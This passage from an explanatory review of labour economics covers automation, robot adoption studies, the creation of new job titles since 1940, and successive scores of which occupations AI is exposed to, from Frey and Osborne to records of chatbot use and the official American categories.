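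The model is better at ranking the groups than at predicting how much they earned. It predicts that the four influences in the table would raise average pay by 23 per cent, but after adjustment for the changing make-up of the workforce, average pay rose by only about 5 per cent. The 2022 version, which included only automation, also missed much of the most educated workers' pay growth.

### The missing technology

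The last column of the table shows the first of two puzzles that Acemoglu and colleagues raise about their own results. Graduates' numbers and relative pay both rose after 1980, so demand for them must have grown much more than their pay did, as in the example of the town.

Suppose graduates' relative pay rises by 20 log points over a period in which the growth in their numbers alone would have cut it by 60. Demand must then have raised it by 80. If automation contributed 11 of those 80 points, it explains 55 per cent of the rise in pay but only 14 per cent of the shift in demand. In the actual calculation, which covers all 500 groups, automation explains 14.5 per cent of the demand shifts, and about 82 per cent have no identified cause.

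In this model, technology that simply makes educated workers more productive has little effect on relative pay, so it explains little of the remaining 82 per cent. Assuming that employers can replace graduates with other workers more easily would not help either, because automation would then have raised graduates' pay less, even though their growing supply would also have depressed it less. The unexplained share resembles the steady trend in Katz and Murphy's equation, which also represented growth in demand from an unidentified source.

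### Hours that fall too much

The second puzzle concerns employment. In a competitive labour market, people work fewer hours only because their pay has fallen. If ε is the percentage by which hours fall when pay falls by 1 per cent, and λ is again the elasticity between tasks, a 1 per cent drop in the demand for a group's labour can have at most these effects:

fall in pay = 1/(λ + ε) per cent

fall in hours = ε/(λ + ε) per cent

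The team set both λ and ε at 0.5, so pay should fall by no more than 1 per cent and hours by no more than 0.5 per cent. The estimated falls are centred on 1.25 per cent for pay and 1.4 per cent for hours. A smaller λ or ε could account for the fall in pay. But no choice of elasticities can account for the fall in hours, because the largest fall the model allows is ε/(λ + ε) per cent, which is always less than 1 per cent.

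Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that both puzzles arise because the model assumes perfect competition for workers. Take a machinist who earns $30 an hour under a union agreement and could earn $20 elsewhere. When a machine takes over the work, the machinist may lose both the job and the extra $10, and may not find work even at the going wage. Employers also have more reason to automate work that costs them $30 than work that costs $20. If many jobs were like this, hours and pay could both fall by more than the competitive model allows. The true shifts in demand might also be smaller than the model implies, leaving less to explain. This is a conjecture, and the team did not estimate a version of the model that includes it.

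### Firms with robots and their rivals

Industrial robots allow a more direct test, because researchers can see which firms, industries and places adopted them. The results depend on what they compare. Suppose a furniture maker with 100 workers buys robots, undercuts a rival of the same size and grows to 105 workers, while the rival shrinks to 90. The firm with robots now has 15 more workers than its rival, but the industry has lost 5 jobs. Cheaper furniture may also leave customers with more to spend in other industries, and neither figure includes the jobs this might create.

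In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found that French manufacturers that bought robots added jobs while their competitors lost them. Only 598 of 55,390 firms bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but they employed 20 per cent of the workforce. Total hours grew by 10.9 per cent more in these firms than in similar firms. A 10 percentage point increase in adoption among a firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5 per cent fall in its own employment. At the average level of adoption, growth at adopting firms raised industry employment by 0.7 per cent and losses at their competitors lowered it by 3.9 per cent, a net fall of 3.2 per cent. The adopters' gains may be overstated, since firms that expect to grow are more likely to buy robots.

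Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder (2026), in *Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand*, found that in Denmark employment ended up about 8 per cent lower even in the firms that automated, mainly because they hired fewer people; departures did not increase. They counted a firm as having automated if, in some year, it spent more than four times its usual amount on machinery. These results may differ from the French ones partly because the studies used different comparison groups. The Danish study compared firms that had automated with firms that would do so later, while the French study compared adopters mostly with firms that never bought robots, some of which were losing business to the adopters. The Danish measure also covers many machines besides robots.

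### Robots in American and German regions

A study of a whole local labour market also counts losses at the rivals of firms that adopt robots, and at shops and builders whose customers have less to spend. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the spread of robots in those industries in Europe. Between 1990 and 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. This lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent in the average zone, relative to a zone without robots. Each robot reduced local employment by about six jobs. The more exposed zones had not been doing worse than the others between 1970 and 1990.

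Robots reduce employment and wages less nationally than locally, because people elsewhere buy the cheaper goods and share in the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 per cent. They calculated these figures with a model of trade between commuting zones, since there is no unaffected country to compare with.

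Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014 and found no effect on total employment. Their margin of error runs from a loss of about three full-time jobs per robot to a gain of four, so it excludes a loss as large as the six jobs per robot estimated for the United States. Manufacturing lost jobs, about two per robot according to *German Robots*, an earlier version of the work, but service firms, especially those that sell to other businesses, hired enough people to offset this.

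German institutions may be part of the reason. The displacement of factory workers was about half as large as in the United States and was concentrated in regions with weaker unions. Plants with robots tended to keep their staff and move them to new, often better-paid tasks. The adjustment fell mainly on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing and started their careers in services instead. More of them also went to university.

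Data on individual workers showed losses that the regional totals had hidden. Average earnings hardly changed, but workers who stayed at their original plant gained, while those who had to leave lost a lot and did not easily recover. Dauth and colleagues found little difference between workers with and without degrees. So in Germany, robots mostly widened earnings gaps among similar factory workers. The American study of 500 groups would miss that kind of inequality because it uses each group's average pay.

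### Changes within occupations

Automation can also change the skills employers want within an occupation. Hellsten and colleagues examined this using 58,728 job advertisements from the Danish firms that automated. They sorted the requested skills into three kinds: soft skills such as working with others, complex technical skills that usually require higher education, and simpler technical skills. They then separated changes in the mix of occupations a firm advertised for, such as more managers and fewer clerks, from changes in the skills it asked for within an occupation, such as different skills for managers.

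Changes within occupations accounted for 14 to 39 per cent of the total change in skill demand around the time of automation. The share was lowest for complex technical skills among managers and professionals, and highest for simpler technical skills in administrative and service jobs. Most of the rest came from changes in the mix of occupations, or from the two kinds of change happening together. These shares describe the change from before to after firms automated, and automation may not have caused all of it.

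To estimate the effect of automation itself, the team again compared firms that had automated with firms that had not yet automated. Among the skills firms wanted in managers and professionals, the share that were soft skills rose by about 8 percentage points. One explanation is that new machinery creates more coordination work, even when it takes over none of a manager's tasks. However, the increase did not appear among firms that imported their machines directly.

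These firms' advertisements for production workers listed much the same skills as before. But their existing production workers took about five more retraining courses a year per hundred employees, often in subjects such as welding and metalwork. Their work may therefore have changed in ways the advertisements did not show.

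## Where new occupations come from, 1940–2023

The estimate that new tasks raised the pay of every group of American workers depends on counts of new job titles. The economist Jeffrey Lin pioneered this measure of new work. Compilers of official occupation lists add entries as people take up jobs that the lists don't contain, so the lists incidentally record how work changes. In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, Lin (2011) used these additions to show that new work was most common in places that already had many graduates and a wide variety of industries.

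### Counting new titles

In a working-paper version of the article, Lin (2009) compared the 1965, 1977 and 1991 editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, and the 1990 and 2000 editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles. Lin counted 1,152 new titles among 12,695 in 1977, 830 among 12,741 in 1991, and 840 among 30,900 in 2000. In the 1991 edition, Lin found and removed 310 entries that looked new only because officials had renamed or recoded them.

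The lists do not give the number of people who hold each title, and public census data place workers only in a few hundred broader occupations. Lin therefore assumed that an occupation's workers are spread evenly across its titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, 5 per cent of its workers count as doing new work. In 2000, 29 of the 30 titles for network and data communication analysts were new, including one for chat room hosts, so nearly everyone in that occupation counted as doing new work.

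In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) extended the count to 1940–2018, using only the census index. People describe their job to the census in their own words, and a coder looks for a matching title among the about 35,000 in the index. When coders keep finding a job that matches no title, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index, first with software and then by hand, to discard titles that had only been reworded. For example, they did not count "Software applications developer" because the index already contained "Software developer". These decisions require judgement, so the count probably still includes some old work under new names.

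The date a title entered the index shows when a job became common, which may be long after someone first did it. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, but "Airplane designer" entered the index only in the 1950 edition. Restaurants employed sommeliers long before 2010, when that title appeared. An occupation that grows for any reason tends to gain titles, because more of its specialities become common enough to list.

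The Census Bureau revises its index of occupational titles irregularly. It added few titles in the 1990 edition and hardly any between 2000 and 2010, so a count for a single decade can reflect the bureau's priorities as much as changes in work. As a check, Autor and colleagues looked up the titles in digitised books. The typical new title entered the index in roughly the decade when its use in books peaked, or the decade before.

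### New work since 1940

| Edition of the index | New title that suggests changing tastes or incomes | New title that suggests a new technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Acrobatic dancer | Automatic welding machine operator |
| 1950 | Tattooer | Airplane designer |
| 1960 | Pageants director | Textile chemist |
| 1970 | Mental-health counselor | Computer application engineer |
| 1980 | Hypnotherapist | Controller of remotely piloted vehicles |
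| 1990 | Conference planner | Circuit layout designer |
| 2000 | Amusement park worker | Artificial intelligence specialist |
| 2010 | Sommelier | Wind turbine technician |
| 2018 | Drama therapist | Cybersecurity analyst |

Using Lin's assumption about employment, Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of Americans working in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers. Later data on individual workers suggest that this method overestimates the shares.

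The kind of new work also changed. Between 1940 and 1980, new work had much the same mix of occupations as existing work, so much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Typists, secretaries, bookkeepers, mechanics and foremen gained workers and job titles quickly. After 1980, new work became much scarcer in construction, transport, production and clerical occupations. Among college-educated workers, new professional work fully offset this decline. Among people with no more than a high-school education, most of the new work that replaced it was in low-paid personal and health services.

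Computers took over routine tasks in middle-paid occupations, and those occupations also generated new specialities more slowly than before. Both changes help explain job polarisation.

### Patents that augment and patents that automate

To find out what creates new work, Autor and colleagues matched the text of every ordinary US patent issued between 1920 and 2018 to occupations. They relied on the difference between job titles, which often name what the worker provides (such as fingernail care or solar power), and the duties listed in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which describe what the worker does.

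Autor and colleagues call a patent an augmentation patent for an occupation if its text resembles the occupation's titles, because it may improve or extend what the occupation provides. They call it an automation patent if its text resembles the occupation's duties, because a machine may be able to perform those duties. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails is an augmentation patent for beauty workers, whose titles include fingernail technician. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine is an automation patent for mail handlers.

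Autor and colleagues measured the resemblance with software that represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words of related meaning, and averaged these lists over each document. They kept the closest 15 per cent of matches in each decade and gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. A single patent can augment one occupation and automate another. A patent for storing confidential information, for example, augments the work of computer scientists and automates that of billing clerks.

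Occupations with many automation patents usually had many augmentation patents too. Between 1940 and 1980, however, telegraph operators, lift operators and typesetters had far more automation than augmentation, while bookkeepers had somewhat more augmentation.

Autor and colleagues found that, within the same broad category, occupations with twice as many augmentation patents gained about 16 per cent more new titles in a decade. Automation patents made no clear difference. The result was similar when they removed each decade's new titles before matching patents to occupations. This check matters because a new title such as "Solar photovoltaic electrician" will naturally resemble solar patents, which could have made the result circular.

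New titles also followed demand. Occupations in industries that faced more Chinese competition after 1990 gained fewer new titles, though the same occupations had shown no such pattern in the previous two decades. Occupations gained titles faster where changes in the population's age structure raised demand, which helps explain the new titles among waiters, housekeepers and practical nurses, whose work had little connection to patents. These results hardly changed after adjustment for each occupation's growth, so they are not explained by growing occupations gaining more titles.

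### Evidence from breakthroughs

Patents and jobs could rise together because customers want more of what an occupation provides, which encourages both invention and hiring. To isolate the effect of invention, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents, which resemble later patents much more than earlier ones. A field with more breakthroughs has more patents of every kind twenty years later. Current patenting does not predict breakthroughs in the next decade, so breakthroughs don't simply happen in fields that already have many patents.

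They therefore compared occupations whose related fields had many breakthroughs two decades earlier with those whose fields had few. On this evidence, doubling the number of augmentation patents raised an occupation's employment by about 2.5 per cent over a decade, relative to other occupations in the same industry, while doubling the number of automation patents lowered it by about 2.9 per cent. After adjustment for workers' characteristics, augmentation raised an occupation's total pay by slightly more than its employment, which suggests that pay per worker rose too.

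The method assumes that nobody foresaw when the breakthroughs would happen, and that they affect jobs twenty years later only through the patents they inspired. The second assumption is doubtful. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo's early draft, *New Technologies and the College Premium* (2025), reports that the age of technology most often mentioned in job advertisements was 34 years in the densest American locations and 52 in the less dense half. A breakthrough may therefore still be spreading through workplaces after two decades, and it may itself cause some of the effect that Autor and colleagues attribute to later patents.

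### Stronger automation after 1980

Autor and colleagues then estimated the effects separately for the periods before and after 1980. The table shows how much employment in an occupation changed over a decade when it had twice as many patents of each kind.

| | 1940–80 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation patents, simple comparison | +1.5% | +0.5% |
| Augmentation patents, using breakthroughs | +3.6% | +1.9% |
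| Automation patents, simple comparison | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Automation patents, using breakthroughs | −1.9% | −3.5% |

After 1980, automation reduced demand for workers more strongly than before, while augmentation raised it no more than before and may have raised it less. Augmentation patents also led to fewer new job titles. These findings fit the slower growth of less educated workers' pay after 1980 and suggest that new tasks do not automatically keep pace with automation.

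The change between the periods is less certain than it looks in the table. In the simple comparison, both differences between the periods are too large to attribute easily to chance, but in the estimates that use breakthroughs, the margins of error for 1940–80 are so wide that neither difference is statistically clear. Autor and colleagues also used a 1939 description of workers' duties for the first period and a 1977 description for the second. They consider their measures too new to prove that automation has accelerated.

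### The people who hold new jobs

The same team later gained access to the job descriptions that individual Americans wrote in government surveys. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) matched the descriptions of about 18 million workers from 2011 and 2014–2023 to titles in the index, and found that 18.3 per cent held jobs introduced since 1970. Lin's assumption would have given 33 per cent for the same workers.

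The assumption fails because a new title usually has few holders at first. In sales, for example, 45 per cent of titles were new, but only 7 per cent of workers held one. In health services, 43 per cent of titles were new and 54 per cent of workers held one, so the error went the other way. Part of the overall gap comes from the stricter matching in the 2026 study, which counted vague or doubtful cases as old work. The earlier figure of 60 per cent since 1940 is probably also too high, but perhaps by a smaller proportion, because titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to gain workers.

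Direct matching confirmed the change in where new work appears. In 1950, more than four in ten workers with titles introduced since 1930 held production or clerical jobs. In 2011–2023, more than four in ten workers with new titles were professionals or managers.

New titles go disproportionately to educated people. People with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold one than high-school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county. Women and city dwellers were also more likely to do new work, while the self-employed were less likely. Workers under 30 were slightly more likely to hold new titles than older workers in the same occupation. Without the adjustment for occupation, however, people aged 30 to 54 were the most likely to hold them, so recent new work is not especially concentrated in the occupations that young people enter.

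### A wage premium that fades

Workers in new jobs earned about 16 per cent more than others, mostly because the jobs were in better-paid occupations. When compared with similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, workers in new jobs earned only 1.8 log points more. The premium was 3.8 log points for new job titles connected with technology and 1.0 for the rest. Autor and colleagues sorted the titles into these groups using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which agreed with human judgement in 95 of the 100 cases they checked.

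Newer job titles paid more than older ones. The table shows the premium over jobs that existed in 1970, in log points, with the same adjustments.

| Title introduced | All new titles | Connected with technology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | +4.7 | +9.1 | +3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −1.3 |

Autor and colleagues explain this by the scarcity of expertise. When solar panels first become common, few electricians know how to install them, and those who do can charge more. That advantage disappears as others learn. *What makes new work different from more work?*, MIT's summary of the study, describes the premium for technology-linked work as more persistent. That premium is higher in every row of the table, but it also falls by twice as many log points between the newest titles and the oldest.

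All of these wages come from 2011–2023, so the table does not follow any title over time. The most recent titles may pay better than the titles of the 1970s did when they were new. Autor and colleagues think this unlikely because the same pattern appears in both groups of titles. Even if the premium does fade, the cause could be falling demand for skills as they age rather than a growing supply of people who have them.

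People in new jobs might have earned more in any job. To examine this, the team followed 1.8 million workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. Of those doing new work in 1940, 19 per cent were doing new work in 1950, compared with 7 per cent of those in older jobs. Workers who had done new work in 1940 earned about 1 per cent more in 1950, whether or not they still did new work. Adjusting for 1940 earnings reduced the difference to 0.7 per cent, which was only marginally significant. The evidence that new work itself teaches valuable skills is therefore fairly weak.

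### Wartime plants

During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories to make military goods. Garin and Rothbaum found that these plants led to lasting job growth in the counties that received them. To test whether the plants also led to new kinds of work, Autor and colleagues compared counties that received plants worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not.

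In 1940, before the plants existed, the two groups of counties had almost the same share of workers in new jobs. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties with plants. In manufacturing the difference was 0.61 points. Nearly all of it came from job titles connected with technology.

People who already lived and worked in these counties in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely than comparable workers elsewhere to hold new kinds of jobs ten years later, so newcomers do not explain the result. The effect is small next to a national share of about 7 per cent, and far too small to account for the plants' full effect on local earnings. It is still unusually good evidence that higher demand can create new specialities, because the counties looked similar beforehand. It also shows that public spending can supply that demand.

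### Skill bias as a feature of young technologies

The idea that expertise loses its scarcity value also leads to a new explanation of the college wage premium. In the model in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026), graduates learn to use new technologies faster than other workers. Their advantage shrinks as a technology ages, because firms standardise it and other workers learn to use it, as happened with computers.

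In the simplest version, from the 2025 draft, relative pay is

wH/wL = (αH/αL)^(1/σ) × (H/L)^(−1/σ)

As in the two-group model, H and L are the supplies of graduates and other workers, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. But αH and αL are now averages of how much the technologies in use rely on each group. These averages depend on how many of those technologies are young.

Suppose graduates have a weight of 60 per cent in new technologies and 30 per cent in old ones, and that new and old technologies are equally important in the economy. Graduates' average weight is then 45 per cent, and other workers' is 55 per cent. If inventors start producing new technologies twice as fast, new technologies become twice as important as old ones, and the average becomes 50 per cent for each group. With σ at 2, graduates' relative pay rises by about 11 per cent. Once the extra technologies have aged,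 the balance between new and old and the pay ratio both return to their original levels, even if the faster pace of invention continues.

Hassan and colleagues traced technologies through the wording of patents and job advertisements. They found that new technologies needed more graduates at first and fewer over time, and that the creation of technologies sped up in the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s. When this history is put into the model, the college premium rises by 32 per cent and then begins to fall in the 2010s. This would explain why demand for graduates slowed while computers continued to improve, which Katz and Murphy's steady trend could not explain.

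The model explains a much smaller share of the growth in demand for graduates than of the rise in their pay premium, and the same was true of automation. In the 2025 draft, the premium rose by 25 log points, while demand for graduates had grown by 105 log points since 1980. The faster pace of invention explained only a quarter of the growth in demand, and the rest was unexplained.

Hassan and colleagues also find that their framework explains why the premium rose first among young workers, assuming the young learn new technologies most easily. Card and Lemieux attributed the same pattern to a shortage of young graduates, so the pattern alone is not enough to choose between the two explanations.

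The model connects skill bias to new occupations by making both depend on how recently a technology appeared. An occupation built around a young technology should employ many graduates at first and more workers without degrees later. The high share of educated people in new jobs and the fading wage premium are consistent with this, but neither is a direct test. Hassan and colleagues followed technologies instead of occupations, and the premium measured by Autor and colleagues compares people with the same education, so it is not limited to graduates.

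### Workers whose jobs disappeared

The Census Bureau rarely removes a title from the index, in case someone reports it again. Researchers can therefore use the index to count new jobs but not lost ones, and even when many new titles appear, more jobs may have been lost elsewhere. Between 1920 and 1940, cities that adopted mechanical telephone switching lost 50 to 80 per cent of their local operators within a decade, according to Feigenbaum and Gross, cited by Autor and colleagues. Researchers cannot tell from the new clerical titles of that period whether any former operator found work under them.

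The linked censuses of 1940 and 1950 could in principle answer such questions, since they follow individuals. But Autor and colleagues included only people who had a job in both years, which leaves out anyone who lost a job and never worked again. The links also rely on surnames, so they miss many women, who made up most of the telephone operators.

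## Forecasts of which occupations AI would affect, 2013–2026

Counts of new job titles can only describe the past, so to look ahead, researchers have rated existing occupations by how much of the work machines could do. They have based these ratings on evidence ranging from experts' opinions and patents to records of what people ask chatbots to do. In 2013 low-paid workers seemed most at risk, but most of the recent ratings are highest for well-paid office work.

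### The forecast of 47 per cent

The best-known early forecast is *The Future of Employment* by Frey and Osborne (2013). They asked machine-learning researchers which of a sample of occupations computers could take over entirely. They then trained a statistical model to predict the answers from the features of each occupation, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. About 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations with a probability above 70 per cent. Frey and Osborne suggested that it might become possible to automate these occupations within a decade or two.

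Frey and Osborne expected three kinds of work to remain difficult for machines: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that requires social skills such as persuasion and negotiation. Low-paid occupations tend to require less creativity and social skill, so they received higher probabilities of automation on average.

The 47 per cent figure, which was not a forecast of job losses, counts every worker in an occupation just above the cut-off and none in an occupation just below it. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected in 2016 that people in the same occupation do different things. One payroll clerk may spend the week entering figures, while another spends much of it sorting out problems with staff. Arntz and her colleagues used a survey in which workers described their own tasks and estimated that only 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk.

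Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation with changes in employment between 2019 and 2024. The table shows some of the occupations with a high probability.

| Occupation | Estimated probability | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% |
| Switchboard operators | 96% | −47% |
| Proofreaders | 84% | −33% |
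| Roofers | 90% | +5% |
| Technical writers | 89% | +9% |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 93% | +28% |
| Models | 98% | +131% |

On average, employment fell by 3 per cent in high-risk occupations and by 6 per cent in moderate-risk ones. It grew by 1.9 per cent in the low-risk group, according to slides on the study from the Chicago Fed. These averages give every occupation equal weight, whatever its size. If the occupation of model were excluded, the average fall in the high-risk group would be about 6 per cent. The comparison covers only 70 occupations, which the team took from the two extremes of a later AI score, and the period includes the pandemic. The forecast did well on telephone and clerical work, but so far it has done poorly on much of the manual work it rated as risky.

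### Machine learning before ChatGPT

In 2018 Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock rated work activities, rather than whole occupations, on features that suit machine learning, such as clearly defined inputs and outputs. The resulting scores for occupations vary little, from 2.60 to 3.55 on a five-point scale across the 750 occupations compared in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Most occupations contain some suitable activities but few consist entirely of them, which suggests that machine learning would change many jobs and replace few outright.

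Felten, Raj and Seamans scored occupations by the human abilities they rely on. They took experts' assessments of progress in AI applications such as image recognition and language modelling. Online workers judged how closely each application related to abilities listed in O*NET, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. An occupation scores highly if it relies on abilities related to the applications that have progressed most. This method does not establish whether AI can do any particular task in an occupation.

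Webb used patents, much as Autor and colleagues did in their study of new work. Webb identified AI patents by keywords such as "neural network", extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles, and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. The resulting score reflects what inventors were working on. It misses AI that nobody patented and includes inventions that no employer ever used. The occupations affected also depend on the branch of AI. RAND (2023) found that patents for speech recognition and language processing mostly concerned occupations that involve communication and writing, while those for planning and control mostly concerned business and finance.

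These scores let researchers look for effects of machine learning before generative AI arrived. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo studied nearly all American online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. Advertisements for people with AI skills grew rapidly, mainly at workplaces whose existing tasks suited AI. As those workplaces adopted AI, they advertised fewer non-AI jobs and asked for different skills in those they did advertise. But the team detected no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries, possibly because too few employers were using AI.

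German wage data from the same period show no sign of harm either. *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (2024) compared Webb's AI exposure scores with daily wage growth between 2012 and 2019. When the comparison adjusted only for starting pay, wages grew about 2.2 log points more for each standard deviation of exposure. With further adjustments, the estimate shrank to between 0.2 and 1.1 points.

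### Scoring tasks against a language model

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, produce text and computer code. Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, designed a score specifically for them, and it became the standard one. For each task in O*NET, raters chose between three answers:

- A language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality. The task counts as 1.
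- A language model alone could not do this, but additional software built on one could. The task counts as 0.5.
- Neither could do it. The task counts as 0.

An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with those in the first group counting fully, those in the second counting half and the rest not counting. Survey researchers have one of the highest scores, about 84 per cent (75 + 0.5 × 19), because human raters put 75 per cent of their tasks in the first group and about 19 per cent in the second. This does not mean that AI could replace 84 per cent of survey researchers, because a machine that halves the time a task takes may not be able to do all of it.

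Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of tasks were exposed to language models, and 19 per cent in occupations where more than half were. These estimates depend heavily on the use of additional software alongside the model. Across all occupations, a language model alone could speed up an average of only 14 per cent of tasks enough to count as exposed, compared with 46 per cent when additional software was included.

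The human raters knew language models well but often knew little about the occupations. The team also had GPT-4 rate the tasks. Later researchers extended this approach to other countries, although people with the same job title can do quite different work in different countries. In a 2025 study, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, combined AI ratings with the views of workers and experts. It estimated that a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3 per cent were in the most exposed category.

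### From low-paid to high-paid work

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the main exposure scores with the median pay of American occupations in *AI and jobs* (2025). The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) gives the correlations. A positive correlation means better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed, and zero means no relationship.

| Score | What researchers rated | Correlation with pay |
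|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whether computers could take over whole occupations | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | How well activities suit machine learning | −0.07 |
| Webb | Overlap between AI patents and tasks | +0.27 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Time that language models could save | +0.42 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Overlap between AI applications and abilities | +0.54 |

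Advances in technology explain part of the change in forecasts. Frey and Osborne's experts thought that most creative and analytical work was beyond computers, but language models later became able to do much of it. Method also matters. The score most closely tied to high pay, from Felten, Raj and Seamans, predates ChatGPT. It gives more weight to mental abilities, which well-paid occupations use more.

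In Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, exposure rises with the preparation an occupation needs, then falls slightly at the highest level. The average score is 6 per cent for occupations that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing, 47 per cent for those that usually need a bachelor's degree, and 43 per cent for those that need a master's degree or more, such as law and pharmacy.

### What people use AI for

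A language model may be able to speed up a task that nobody uses it for. AI companies can see what people use their models for. The Anthropic Economic Index, which Handa and colleagues introduced in 2025, matches conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to O*NET tasks and calculates each task's share of use.

The index also classifies conversations as "automative", where the person hands the task over to Claude, or "augmentative", where the person works with Claude. Automative use includes asking for a finished report and taking the result, or only passing error messages back until a program works. Augmentative use includes revising a draft together with Claude, asking for an explanation or having Claude check work already done. In the first release, 57 per cent of conversations were augmentative and 43 per cent were automative. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the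 Coal Mine?*, prefer "complementary" to "augmentative" because economists already use "augmenting" for technology that multiplies a worker's output.

The distinction describes conversations and may not match the effect on jobs. A programmer who hands a routine function to Claude may use the time saved to design a better product. An editor who works through every draft with Claude may finish twice as many, so the publisher may need fewer editors.

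Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft took a similar approach, analysing 200,000 US conversations with the Copilot assistant from nine months of 2024. As Broady and colleagues describe it, an occupation's score depends on how many of its work activities people bring to Copilot, how often Copilot completes them successfully, and how much of each activity it can cover. Telemarketers, for example, score 0.66, 0.86 and 0.60 on these three measures and 0.40 overall. Dredge operators score zero overall because hardly anyone uses Copilot for their activities. The highest-scoring occupations were in writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service, many of which Frey and Osborne had considered relatively safe.

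Records of AI use have their own bias, because each company sees only its own customers. They also cannot show whether users work in the occupation their requests relate to, so a student who asks for help with code adds to the measured use of AI in programming.

Anthropic (2026) combined its records of Claude use with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings in a measure of observed exposure. A task that a model could speed up adds little to this measure if people rarely use Claude for it. Exposure scores and records of use agree on the broad ranking of occupations. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compared 22 large groups of occupations and found a correlation of 0.80 between one exposure score and use of Claude, though use was typically only about a fifth as high as the score.

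### The official American categories

On 27 August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure, with 206 in the top category. The Bureau combined five outside sources, according to TechInformed, a trade publication, and did not rate any tasks itself. Three of the sources estimate what AI could do, and the other two record use of Claude and Copilot. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists web developers, customer service representatives and personal financial advisers among the occupations with very high exposure, and firefighters, dental hygienists and housekeeping cleaners among those with low exposure.

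The categories compare occupations with one another, so they would not change if AI improved equally at every kind of work. They also provide little information about robots, because most of the underlying scores concern language models. The Bureau warns that the categories do not distinguish automation from complementary use and do not forecast employment or wages.

### Disagreements and ageing

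The exposure scores differ least for work that AI can hardly do. Nordqvist describes a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale in which plumbers had minimal exposure on all seven scores, while the scores differed more for highly exposed occupations. This complicates research because studies of employment often compare the most exposed occupations with the rest.

Even raters who use the same rubric disagree. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters and GPT-4 gave the same answer for only 66 per cent of tasks. When tasks that need additional software are counted fully, 15 occupations are completely exposed according to the human ratings and 86 according to GPT-4's. GPT-4's ratings also imply that a language model alone could halve the time needed for all of a mathematician's tasks, while the human ratings imply this for at most two-thirds of them.

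In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading AI models this rubric and the same tasks. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of up to 3.6, and agreement between models was as low as 57 per cent. In a comparison of American counties, one model's ratings produced a statistically significant negative estimate of AI's effect on the labour market, while another's produced a positive estimate that was not significant.

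Scores also go out of date. Cohere (2026), an AI company, points out that a fixed score describes particular AI systems at one moment. Eloundou and colleagues gave some tasks half weight because the necessary software did not yet exist or would need further investment. Counting those tasks fully once employers have the software would raise survey researchers' score from 84 to 94 per cent, and the average for all occupations from 30 to 46 per cent.

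Dominski and Lee (2025) tried to solve this problem by having newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude, rate the tasks, so that the score changes as AI advances. But the models disagree, which makes changes in the score hard to interpret. If a newer model gives a higher rating, AI may have become more capable, or the new model may tend to give higher ratings. Records of AI use avoid this difficulty, but they also change when a company attracts different customers.

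### Exposure and the direction of demand

As in the bookkeeper example, demand for workers depends on how much more customers buy when the work becomes cheaper. If exposed tasks fill half of an occupation's hours and AI halves the time they take, the same output needs 25 per cent fewer hours. Demand for the workers' time then falls unless customers buy at least a third more, and the exposure score does not measure how much they will buy.

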